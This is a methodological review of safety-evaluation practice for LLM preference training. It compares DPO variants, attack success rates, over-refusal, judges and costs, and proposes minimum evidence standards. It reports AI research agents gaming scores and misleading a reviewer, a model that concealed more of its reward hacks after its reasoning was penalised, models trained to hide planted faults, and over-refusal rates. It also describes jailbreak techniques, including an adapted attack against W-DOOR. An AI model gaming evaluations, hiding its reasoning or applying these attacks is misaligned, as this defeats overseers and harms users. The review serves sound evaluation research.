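Beyer and colleagues also present the case against demanding larger tests. Attacks take a lot of compute, and GCG with its usual settings runs the model 256,000 times for each prompt. A test with 900 prompts would need about 230 million runs for every model in the comparison. Small tests let researchers with little money try more ideas, and a strict minimum size could exclude them.

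Small tests can also be enough when the effect is large. In the Suan experiments, DPO reduced the average harmful-response rate from 41.8% to 6.1%. By the formula for unpaired comparisons, about 20 prompts per model would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, but detecting the difference between DPO's 6.1% and SafeDPO's 3.6% would take about 1,150. Beyer and colleagues cite an attack paper that showed convincingly, with only 50 requests, that adaptive attacks succeed at very high rates.

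Careful selection can make a small test more informative. One study found that a model's answers to 100 well-chosen questions could closely predict its score on the more than 15,000 questions of MMLU. This works less well for rare failures, because 100 prompts can't show how a model handles a kind of harmful request that nobody thought to include.

One objection to the search for perfect judges is that people disagree about what is harmful, so every judge will make some debatable decisions, and researchers can only keep improving the definitions and classifiers. This is a fair reason to accept imperfect judges, but not a judge that is harsher on one of the two models in a comparison. Researchers can detect that bias by reading a sample of responses from each model.

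Finally, Beyer and colleagues point out that machine learning has often progressed despite poor measurements. Improvements developed on one image dataset usually carried over to others, and image generators improved rapidly although critics had shown that the standard scores often disagreed with human perception. Over several years, other groups try the promising ideas and drop the ones that don't work. A reader of a new method paper can't yet rely on that process. In research on defences for image classifiers, it took repeated outside attacks to expose the failures.

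## Whether gains on fixed prompts carry over to attacks and unseen failures

A safety gain can be much larger than the noise and still apply only to the kind of request tested. Researchers have checked how far gains extend by attacking trained models, testing them on new benchmarks, and having other models audit them in open-ended conversations. In these tests, the gains often shrink, and sometimes a different method performs best.

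### Training on some attacks and testing on others

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) tested whether DPO can protect models against kinds of attack absent from its training data. They gathered 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets and combined them with 20 styles of jailbreak to make 61,830 prompts. They split the prompts so that no harm topic or attack style appeared in both training and test. The training topics included cybercrime and violent crime. The test set covered illegal weapons and drugs, non-violent crime and health, and used nine attack styles, including the two that had worked best on the original models.

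The experiment used Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. The developers of all four models had already applied DPO, so this was an extra round of DPO. Each preference pair contained one of the model's own unsafe answers and a safe answer from a different model. After training, the attack success rate fell by 10% to 30%, which appears to mean percentage points. For three of the four models, most of the improvement came within the first 2,000 pairs.

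DPO's benefits can therefore carry over to unfamiliar attacks, but the success rate varied far more between attack styles than between harm topics. A paper that tests only one style of jailbreak can miss most of this variation, even if it covers many topics. Models also differed in their weaknesses, even within the same family.

The judge, Llama Guard 3 8B, limits how precise these rates can be. Five of the researchers labelled 1,000 responses, with three people per response. The judge agreed with them 78% of the time when they were certain, slightly above their 75% agreement with each other. But a judge that disagrees with people on about a fifth of responses gives only weak support for the abstract's figure of about 5% for the most successful attack style after training.

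The larger Llama was the safest model but also the most prone to over-refusal. After training on nearly 4,000 pairs, it refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. The study tested resistance to unfamiliar jailbreaks using ready-made templates, so it does not show what an attacker who adapts to the model could do.

### Whether DPO's loss can teach refusal

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO is poorly suited to teaching refusal. Their argument concerns how strongly the loss pushes the model at each step. For a safe response $y_s$ and a harmful one $y_h$, DPO changes the model's parameters in proportion to

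$$w\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)\big],\qquad w=\frac{\rho(y_h)^\beta}{\rho(y_s)^\beta+\rho(y_h)^\beta}$$

Here $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which changing the parameters $\theta$ raises the probability of $y$ fastest, and $\rho$ is again the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The weight $w$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap between the two responses grows, regardless of which response's probability has changed.

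Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, as in the paper's experiments, and training has made the harmful response 10,000 times less likely but left the probability of the refusal unchanged. Then $w$ is about 0.01, so training on this pair has almost stopped.

Zhao and colleagues' own method, DOOR, gives each response its own term. Without the extra training examples described below, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)\;-\;\tfrac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\log\rho(y_h)\big)$$

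The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the refusal, and its gradient shrinks only as the refusal's probability approaches 1. The second term makes the harmful response less likely. The researchers also train the model to return to a refusal when a harmful answer has already begun. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot".

The argument is sound, but its strength depends on the settings. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $w$ in the same example would still be 0.28, and SafeDPO's margin also keeps the gradient strong for longer. Whatever the settings, DPO's loss can fall without the refusal becoming more likely, which is a known weakness of the method.

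The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Representation Rerouting is an existing defence that changes a model's internal states to block harmful answers. The researchers tested it only on Llama.

| Model | Training | Multi-turn | Prefilling | Suffix (GCG) | Suffix (AutoDAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Original model | 52.1% | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama | Supervised fine-tuning | 51.1% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
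| Llama | DPO | 52.1% | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Llama | DOOR | 48.9% | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| Llama | W-DOOR | 44.7% | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| Llama | Representation Rerouting | 21.3% | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma | Original model | 55.4% | 34.6% | 19.0% | 9.8% |
| Gemma | Supervised fine-tuning | 50.5% | 1.0% | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemma | DPO | 44.6% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemma | DOOR | 52.5% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
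| Gemma | W-DOOR | 34.7% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 2.0% |

DOOR and W-DOOR stopped nearly all prefilling attacks, but their extra training examples resemble prefilling attacks more than they resemble the other attacks. Both methods also beat DPO against suffix attacks, though by a smaller margin. Multi-turn attacks still worked about half the time on most of the trained models, which Zhao and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of multi-turn conversations in the training data.

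The Llama multi-turn rates are all consistent with a test of 94 dialogues. If the test is that size, DPO and supervised fine-tuning differ by one dialogue, and W-DOOR improves on the original model by seven, a difference that could be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues' results table casts doubt on their conclusion that methods rank consistently across attacks and that prefilling is therefore a reliable measure of overall robustness. Representation Rerouting did worse than DPO against prefilling but far better against every other attack, and on Gemma, DPO did better than DOOR against multi-turn attacks. If the paper had tested only prefilling, Representation Rerouting would have ranked near the bottom, although it was one of the strongest defences.

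The effect on over-refusal is hard to judge. Zhao and colleagues report refusal rates on XSTest of 40% to 46% for every model in the table, including the untrained ones. Harmful prompts make up 44% of XSTest, so these rates may cover the whole set. If so, an ideal model would score 44%, and a lower rate would not be better.

### A ranking that reversed under attack

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They argue that safety training can produce near-perfect scores by teaching shortcuts, such as refusing because of alarming words or the chat template around each message. When they removed the template, one model's rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 99% to 78%.

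The method first finds the words that most affect whether the model refuses. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests containing those words, and the model trains on these as well as on harmful requests. A second part of the training teaches it to respond safely even without access to the template.

The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters. The first column covers 933 harmful requests, many already written as jailbreaks, from three test sets. The second gives the average success rate of three automated attacks on 100 harmful prompts. One attack adds suffixes to the request and the other two rewrite it, and all three search for prompts that work on the model being tested. The last column averages results over three sets of 100 harmless prompts.

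| Training | Unsafe responses, 933 requests | Success of three attacks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 17.3% | 48.7% |
| DeShortcut-Align, supervised | 13.9% | 8.3% | 33.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.1% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| DeShortcut-Align, reinforcement learning | 2.9% | 2.3% | 31.0% |

With both kinds of training, the standard version looked safer on the 933 requests but did worse under attack. Over-refusal probably explains part of this. A model that refuses three-quarters of harmless but suspicious requests will also refuse nearly every harmful one on the list, and an attack can succeed by making a request look less suspicious.

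The evidence for DeShortcut-Align is good but limited. RealSafe-R1, an existing safety-trained model, had an average attack success rate of 6.3%, lower than the supervised version of DeShortcut-Align but higher than the other version. Two of the three attacks are similar rewriting attacks, so the test is less varied than the number of attacks suggests. None of the attacks was designed with knowledge of the method, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't look for other shortcuts that models may rely on.

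### Ten alignment failures and a held-out benchmark

The most thorough test of whether gains carry over is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods and checked the results in several ways. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours.

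The ten problems were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (earning a good score without doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty. For each one, the agents optimized a score built from three to five benchmarks. On a single benchmark $b$, the score was

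$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

which is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that training closed. Raising a score from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved got zero.

Each problem had one further benchmark that the agents didn't know existed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test and tries to draw out bad behaviour. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Finally, they applied the best methods to larger models.

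On the optimized benchmarks, the best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy. On the hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten problems, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods had no effect there. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the Petri scores improved for almost every problem and conversation length.

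This is strong evidence that training methods can generalize beyond the benchmarks used to develop them. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose hidden benchmarks to test the same mechanism in new circumstances. For example, a method for stopping a model from lying under pressure was not supposed to stop it from lying on instruction. For power seeking, the hidden test was a set of unseen games from one of the optimized benchmarks. The study shows that gains carry over to new examples of a known failure, but it provides much less evidence about failures that nobody has listed.

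The researchers checked for lost abilities by testing every method on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions. They rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions, the check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

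The paper states that the methods "largely" preserve general capability. The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits "largely" from the matching sentence in its results and adds "reliably" to the title. The paper's more careful wording is accurate because a model became noticeably worse at following instructions.

### What happened with only one benchmark

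Many method papers report a single safety benchmark, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner also had agents optimize just one. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimized for. On two other benchmarks it closed 2% and −12%, so the model got worse on one of them.

They repeated the test for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents. Each team optimized for HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT, and the researchers then tested the team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks the team hadn't optimized for. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. On the three other benchmarks, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for each winning method.

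This is a problem for a paper that uses the same list of harmful requests to develop a method and to report its success. The agents had never seen the test questions and only received scores, as human researchers do when they try several versions of a method and keep the best.

Optimizing a single benchmark also rewarded over-refusal. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed the study's over-refusal check closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for those that passed. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when passing required at least 58%.

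The same happened on a larger scale when twelve agents spent a week improving GLM-4-32B on ten kinds of harm at once. The highest-scoring version closed far more of the gap than the eventual winner on nine of the ten, but it failed the over-refusal check. The agents optimized the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test. This limit also applies to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Claude Sonnet 5 trained with about 2,400 examples. It scored 65% on alignment, close to the released model's 72%, but Claude Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for the audit that produced the score.

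### Choosing the best of many scores

The agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem, and the researchers reported the best. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that this makes the winning score too high, because luck helps determine which method wins. If 150 methods each had a true score of 50% on a test of 200 questions, the best measured score would still be about 59% on average.

The hidden benchmark avoids this bias when the researchers use it to test the method that ranked first on the optimized score. For the Petri audits and larger models, they chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark, so they relied on Petri as the fresh test. Method papers rarely hold out two separate tests.

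The bias also affects a comparison with people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people had one attempt each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The paper rightly doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

Audits of weaker methods suggest how well a benchmark score predicts behaviour in conversation. For two problems, the researchers ranked the methods by optimized score and ran 100 Petri audits on each of four methods.

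| Method's rank on the optimized score | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Lowest 1% | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lowest 10% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking, with little or no further gain from the middle to the top. The lowest-ranked method slightly improved scores on every deception benchmark but made the model more deceptive in conversation than it was with no training. The researchers say that four methods tested on two problems can't establish a general rule. Still, a small benchmark gain, or a small lead over a method that already scores well, may bring no improvement outside the benchmark.

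Some agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%, and the researchers excluded them. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery". Other agents built training data to imitate a benchmark's format or misled the automated reviewer about their plans. None of these runs produced a reported method. The true rate may be higher, because the monitor relied on the agents' actions and written reasoning, which may not reveal their intentions.

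### When training changes what a model admits

In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that made a model's written reasoning less informative. A penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the reasoning as well as the answers. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone who monitored only the reasoning.

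Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions themselves, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose from 100 to 126, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it to mention a smaller share of its hacks.

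*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the accident as a reason why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The accident also matters for method papers on reasoning models, because if the training reward depends on the reasoning, a fall in openly harmful or dishonest thoughts can't show that the model's behaviour has improved. Researchers need to check the answers or actions separately.

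### How often audits find a hidden behaviour

A conversation-based audit examines behaviour directly, but it can also miss faults. To measure how often, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 faults in each, such as flattery, deference to users who are wrong, or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They then trained the models not to confess. Of the two techniques they used for this, KTO, a preference method, made the faults harder to find than ordinary fine-tuning did.

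An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs per model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Investigator's tools or target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Conversation plus the best tool | 58.0% |
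| Hardest type of model, average over tools | 22.2% |

Behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers, such as flattery, were easy to find, but those that appeared only under certain conditions were much harder. For example, some models behaved normally unless a user said they worked at Anthropic, in which case they gave only positive feedback. The investigator rarely noticed this without a special tool.

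Petri's transcripts helped the investigator identify some behaviours. It identified excessive deference in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them. But it also relied on them too much and overlooked behaviours it would otherwise have found. Petri's standard scenarios focus largely on high-stakes sabotage, so they gave few clues about many of the planted faults.

These figures suggest that an open-ended audit with no findings is weak evidence of safety. If there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit would find it 35.5% of the time and never raise a false alarm, the chance after a clean audit is still 6.7%. Real auditors may do worse, because the investigator in this study knew there was something to find, or better, if they use a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to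 detect than those that arise naturally.

The low success rates matter less for Chen, Wen and Kirchner's Petri results. Their auditor had to provoke a failure specified in advance, which is easier than identifying an unknown one. Most method papers could include a targeted audit like this for the failure they claim to reduce, but it wouldn't show whether the same training had introduced a different fault.

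## A minimum safety evaluation for a method paper

How much evidence a method paper needs depends on what it claims. A win rate can support a claim about preference, but a claim about deployment needs tests that most people who develop training methods can't run. The table lists the minimum evidence for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
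| Preference | A win rate with the prompts, baseline and judge named, and a statement that the authors did not test safety | Similar judges will tend to prefer the new model's responses to similar prompts | Fewer harmful answers |
| Harmlessness | Harmful-response and over-refusal rates that meet the nine requirements listed below | The model answers similar plain requests harmfully less often, at a known price in refusals | Resistance to people who reword a request |
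| Robustness | The evidence for harmlessness, plus named attacks of different kinds at a stated effort, at least one attack adapted to the method, and a held-out test | These attacks succeed less often at this effort | Resistance to stronger or newer attacks |
| Deployment | Tests of the finished system with its filters, tools, users and oversight | This system is safe enough for this setting | The safety of other systems built with the same method |

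Developers who make a deployment claim also need to check what their benchmarks leave out. Solanke recommends auditing language coverage, maintenance, overlap between tests and incompatible metrics. Of the 195 safety benchmarks in his catalogue, 165 are in English only, so even good scores on many benchmarks may be weak evidence that a model is safe for a service whose customers write in Swahili.

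### Preference claims

A paper that claims only that judges prefer its model's responses doesn't need a safety test, but it has to say that it has none. The SimPO paper does this in its limitations section. The abstract would be a better place, because many readers read only that. One sentence is enough, such as "We did not measure how often the trained models answer harmful requests." Such a paper should also use the word "preferred" instead of "aligned".

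The minimum requires only the disclosure, not a harmful-response rate from every method paper, because that rate doesn't affect whether judges prefer the responses. Authors still have good reasons to measure it, as do developers before they adopt a method. Preference training can make a model less safe without anyone noticing, as it did with ORPO. The test also takes little compute, since a single GPU can generate 1,000 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model in a few minutes.

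### Harmlessness claims

Most of the requirements for a harmlessness claim come from Beyer and colleagues. The others are inferences from studies in which a paper that didn't meet them would have misled its readers.

| Subject | Minimum | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts | Separate results for each | Beyer and colleagues |
| Absolute rates | A harmful-response rate for every model, even if the paper also gives win rates | Inference |
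| Over-refusal | A refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | Beyer and colleagues |
| Coherence | Quality scores on ordinary questions, and a separate count of invalid responses | Inference |
| Source of the prompts | At least one test set from a different source than the training data | Inference from a warning by Beyer and colleagues |
| Judges | Two judges, plus about 100 responses checked by hand | Beyer and colleagues |
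| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for every main result | Beyer and colleagues |
| Sampling | Several answers per request, at settings that users would meet | Beyer and colleagues |
| Baselines | The same amount of tuning for every method | Inference |

Beyer and colleagues ask for larger datasets but don't set a minimum size. About 1,000 harmful requests would be a reasonable default, because that is usually enough to detect a fall in the harmful-response rate from 20% to 15%, even without a paired comparison.

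The choice of harmless prompts matters as much as their number. Beyer and colleagues consider XSTest unambiguous but small. One of its prompts asks how to stab a balloon so that it pops, and no developer would want a model to refuse that. OR-Bench is much larger, but a language model generated its prompts, and some could serve a harmful purpose. One asks for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. Refusing it may follow the developer's policy, so a high refusal rate on OR-Bench is harder to interpret. Beyer and colleagues suggest extending XSTest or using CoCoNot, a dataset with 1,306 similar prompts. They also note that over-refusal tests take little compute, because each prompt needs only one response.

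Papers can also report a joint score for harmlessness and willingness to help. Solanke describes NESSiE, a benchmark whose joint score credits a model only if it withholds forbidden information in one task and provides permitted information in a matching task. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero. A joint score is a useful addition, but readers still need the separate rates to see which kind of mistake a model makes.

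Beyer and colleagues ask dataset makers to define separate training and test sets. This prevents a model from training on the test questions, but the two sets may still be similar enough to inflate the model's score. The minimum evaluation therefore uses prompts from a different source than the training data. A paper can also report a test from the training source, as the SafeDPO paper does.

If a model answers 4% of requests harmfully, a hand check of 100 random responses will include only about four harmful ones, too few to show whether the judge recognizes harm. Authors can learn more by drawing half of the sample from responses that a judge flagged and hiding from the checker which model wrote each one. They should also check the new model and its closest rival separately, because a judge can be stricter with one of them. Even then, a sample of 100 reveals only large biases. If the judge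 is wrong about 10 of 100 random responses, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 5% to 18%.

Sampling ten answers per request is workable. A request that draws a harmful answer 10% of the time then has a 65% chance of producing at least one, but at a rate of 1% the chance is only about 10%. Papers should report both the average harmful-response rate and the share of requests with at least one harmful answer. Confidence intervals must treat requests, not answers, as the sample, because ten answers to the same request are not independent. Counting 1,000 requests as 10,000 independent tests would make the intervals too narrow.

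Beyer and colleagues also want papers to state the numerical precision, the chat template and the exact judge setup, and to let the model finish its answer before the judge scores it. These steps require almost no extra resources.

### Robustness claims

A robustness claim needs to be tested with attacks that work in different ways. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a defence trained against the suffix attack GCG. R2D2 also resisted AutoDAN fairly well, but AutoDAN, like GCG, tries to make the model begin with a fixed phrase such as "Sure, here". R2D2 remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. A paper that tested only GCG and AutoDAN would have missed this weakness.

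Papers should compare models at the same level of attacker effort. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the attacker's budget or the success rate, and separating attacks that get one try from attacks that get many. They observe that GCG can often succeed with far fewer steps than its default setting. A plot of success rate against attacker effort would show how quickly a defence fails, which a single figure at the maximum budget hides.

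Such a plot also helps to expose a faulty attack. Schwinn and colleagues describe two checks from research on image classifiers: an attack should do better with a larger budget, and an attack without limits should always succeed. They explain that the second check doesn't carry over to language models, because automated attacks can fail even without limits. Authors can instead run every attack on the model they started from. If an attack fails there too, its failure on the new model doesn't show that the defence is good. Even a small bug can make an attack fail more often. In one experiment by Beyer and colleagues, mishandling an invisible whitespace token cut GCG's success rate by 28%.

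At least one attack has to exploit knowledge of the method. For example, W-DOOR gives extra weight to words such as "cannot", so an attacker might tell the model to avoid those words. This requirement comes mainly from the repeated failures of defences for image classifiers. There is no standard way to design such an attack, and Schwinn and colleagues warn that adapting one to a language model takes a lot of human effort. But they also cite an attack that combined prompts written by people with automated search and succeeded almost every time.

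Finally, authors need a test that they didn't use to choose the method or its settings. Beyer and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers release new held-out sets regularly, for instance every quarter. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had their AI agents write a short paper on each method, without results, before training. The system then locked the text so that no agent could change its explanation after seeing a score. Human researchers could likewise lock their choice of attacks, judges and main comparison before seeing results.

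### What the minimum costs

The following estimate is for comparing a new method with its starting model and two rival methods, using a model with 8 billion parameters. It assumes that a GPU costs \$3 an hour and generates 2,500 tokens a second, and that answers average 500 tokens. The researchers' time costs \$150 an hour, which is what Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid experienced people.

| Task | Assumptions | GPU hours | Working hours |
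|---|---|---|---|
| Generate answers | Four models, each with ten answers to 1,000 harmful requests and one answer to 1,000 harmless ones | 2.4 | – |
| Run two judges | Ten verdicts a second | 2.4 | – |
| Tune two rival methods | Twelve settings each, six GPU hours per training run | 144 | – |
| Check responses by hand | 100 from each of two models, two minutes per response | – | 6.7 |
| Total for harmlessness | About \$1,450 | 149 | 6.7 |
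| GCG | 100 requests on two models, 17 minutes per request | 57 | – |
| PAIR | The same requests, up to 60 attempts each | 1 | – |
| Adapted attack | One week of work, with as much computation as GCG | 57 | 40 |
| Check successful attacks by hand | 200 responses, two minutes each | – | 6.7 |
| Addition for robustness | About \$7,350 | 115 | 46.7 |

The figure of six GPU hours per training run comes from SafeDPO, which took 23 minutes to train. Kim and colleagues used a machine with 16 GPUs. The time for GCG follows from the 256,000 runs of the model that Beyer and colleagues count for each request. If every run processes 100 tokens, each token takes 16 billion operations, and the GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second, one request takes

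$$\frac{256{,}000 \times 100 \times (1.6\times10^{10})}{4\times10^{14}} \approx 1{,}000\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 17 minutes. A coherence check on a few hundred ordinary questions would add only minutes.

The harmlessness and robustness tests together cost about \$8,800. GPUs account for less than a tenth of that, so the pay rate matters far more than the price of computation. At the £9 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid their human raters, checking 200 responses would cost about £60. Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of an AI agent doing research at about \$4 an hour, so 40 hours on the adapted attack would cost \$160. But their agents designed training methods, not attacks, so a person should probably still review the result.

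The estimate assumes small attack tests. A hundred requests are about enough to detect a fall in the attack success rate from 50% to 30%, but too few to detect a much smaller fall. With 1,000 requests, GCG alone would take 570 GPU hours, or about \$1,700. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about nine times as much computation.

### Whether the minimum excludes small laboratories

The common objection that only rich laboratories can afford larger tests is weak for harmlessness claims. Cherednichenko and Klypa ran all their experiments on one GPU. They tested six versions of each of eight models on roughly 3,000 harmful and harmless prompts, or at least 140,000 responses. The evaluation estimated above needs only 44,000. They could have tested fewer models and used the time saved to tune the rival methods. They could also have calculated intervals from their existing results.

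The objection is stronger for robustness claims, since adapting an attack takes skilled work and larger attack tests take a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues propose a compromise in which each new benchmark would come with a small, fixed development split for trying out ideas and a full test required for headline claims. Researchers would all use the same small split instead of picking 40 or 100 prompts of their own.

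A fixed split would also save the field money. When a paper reports results on its own selection of prompts, even a small, cheap test can be expensive for later researchers, who have to rerun the older method, and sometimes retrain it, to compare a new one with it. Releasing the trained models, as the SACPO paper did, can reduce this expense further.

Beyer and colleagues see a risk that reviewers will start to accept results from the small split as sufficient, leaving researchers with no reason to run the full test. They want the benchmark's documentation to state which claims each part can support, and they want reviewers to insist on the full test for important claims. Researchers may also tune their methods to the small split over many rounds. The full test would reveal some of this tuning, but both parts of a benchmark usually contain the same kind of prompt, so a test from another source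 is still necessary.

Matching the required tests to the claim answers much of the remaining objection. A small group with an interesting new loss can publish win rates and say that it hasn't tested safety. If it can afford the harmlessness tests but no attacks, it can report fewer harmful answers to plain requests, but it can't claim robustness, even if it lacked only the money to test for it. Other groups can then attack the released model.

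### Six papers compared with the minimum

| Paper | Main claim relevant to safety | Evidence that meets the minimum | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None beyond matching human preferences | Win rates on named tasks, with a human check of the judge on one task | A statement that the authors did not test safety |
| SimPO | "Potential for safety alignment" | Win rates, and a statement that the method doesn't explicitly consider safety | A safety test to support the remark about potential |
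| SafeDPO | Far fewer unsafe responses | Absolute rates, over-refusal, a second source of prompts, several judges and human labels | Intervals in the main tables, repeated sampling, separate tuning of each rival |
| Suan | "Superior safety alignment" | Absolute rates, several sources of prompts, two over-refusal tests and quality scores | Intervals, a named safety judge, a hand check, equal tuning |
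| DOOR and W-DOOR | Resistance to a wide range of jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack and a second source of prompts | Intervals in the main table, a clear over-refusal rate, an attack adapted to the method |
| Automated researchers | Large reductions in ten listed failures, including jailbreaks | A hidden benchmark, conversation-based audits and tests on larger models | An attack adapted to the winning methods |

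None of the six papers meets every requirement for its claim. SimPO comes closest because it mostly claims no more than it measured and states what it left out. DPO's claim is just as modest, but its discussion of limitations doesn't mention safety, so readers must notice for themselves that the experiments never tested it.

SafeDPO has the best evidence for a plain harmlessness claim, since it includes human labels and reports the method's over-refusal. Its remaining gaps would be fairly easy to close. For example, Kim and colleagues used the same settings for all versions of DPO instead of tuning each one. The paper has no attack tests, which is acceptable as long as nobody reads "safe" as "resistant to jailbreaks".

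The Suan paper is less clear about what it claims. Cherednichenko and Klypa say that they use red-teaming benchmarks to evaluate "robustness to adversarial and harmful instructions", yet they list robustness to jailbreaks as future work. Under the minimum evaluation, their evidence supports only a harmlessness claim. Their safety results table marks entries in grey where a model's answers had become so poor that the safety score was meaningless, a good practice that more papers should adopt.

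The paper also seems to use several answers per request without saying how many. With one answer to each of the 100 requests in MaliciousInstruct, every rate would be a whole percentage, but the paper reports figures such as 9.9%. Readers need the number of answers as well as the number of requests to calculate a confidence interval.

Zhao and colleagues make the most ambitious claim among the four papers, not counting DPO's, that introduce a new loss, and only they attack their models. They took some of their training requests from SORRY-Bench and tested on a separate part of that dataset and on HarmBench, which is a sensible combination. They used the same learning rate for all the methods and the same $\beta$ for the preference methods, so a rival method might have done better with its own settings. They say that other types of jailbreak still need testing.

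The automated researchers study has the strongest evidence that gains carry over to new tests. Its jailbreak benchmarks used an added suffix, a role-play character and a rewritten request, so a method had to withstand all three to score well. But these benchmarks came from existing work, and no attacker designed a prompt against the winning method. The study therefore supports a claim about resistance to familiar kinds of jailbreak, but not to attackers who study the method first.

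### What conferences ask for

Authors have little reason to meet such a standard if reviewers don't ask for it. Beyer and colleagues want reviewers to consistently reject papers that ignore good practice, and conference organizers to write mandatory guidelines for each subfield. They note that NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences, have begun to publish reproducibility guidelines, but they think general rules are easy to dismiss because some will be unrealistic or irrelevant for any given paper.

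In 2025, NeurIPS required authors to complete a checklist on whether the claims in the abstract and introduction reflected the paper's contributions, whether the paper discussed its limitations, and whether it reported error bars or other information about statistical significance. The checklist also covered the computing resources behind the experiments. Authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason. ICLR encouraged authors to add a statement on reproducibility but didn't require one. In their general rules, neither conference told reviewers of a safety paper to look for an over-refusal rate, a second judge or an adapted attack.

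SafeDPO was accepted to ICLR 2026 although its main tables have no confidence intervals, and a general checklist would not have prompted reviewers to ask how the method was likely to behave under attack. A guideline for papers on post-training could start with two questions. Does the abstract claim anything beyond preference? If so, where does the paper report how often each model answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones?
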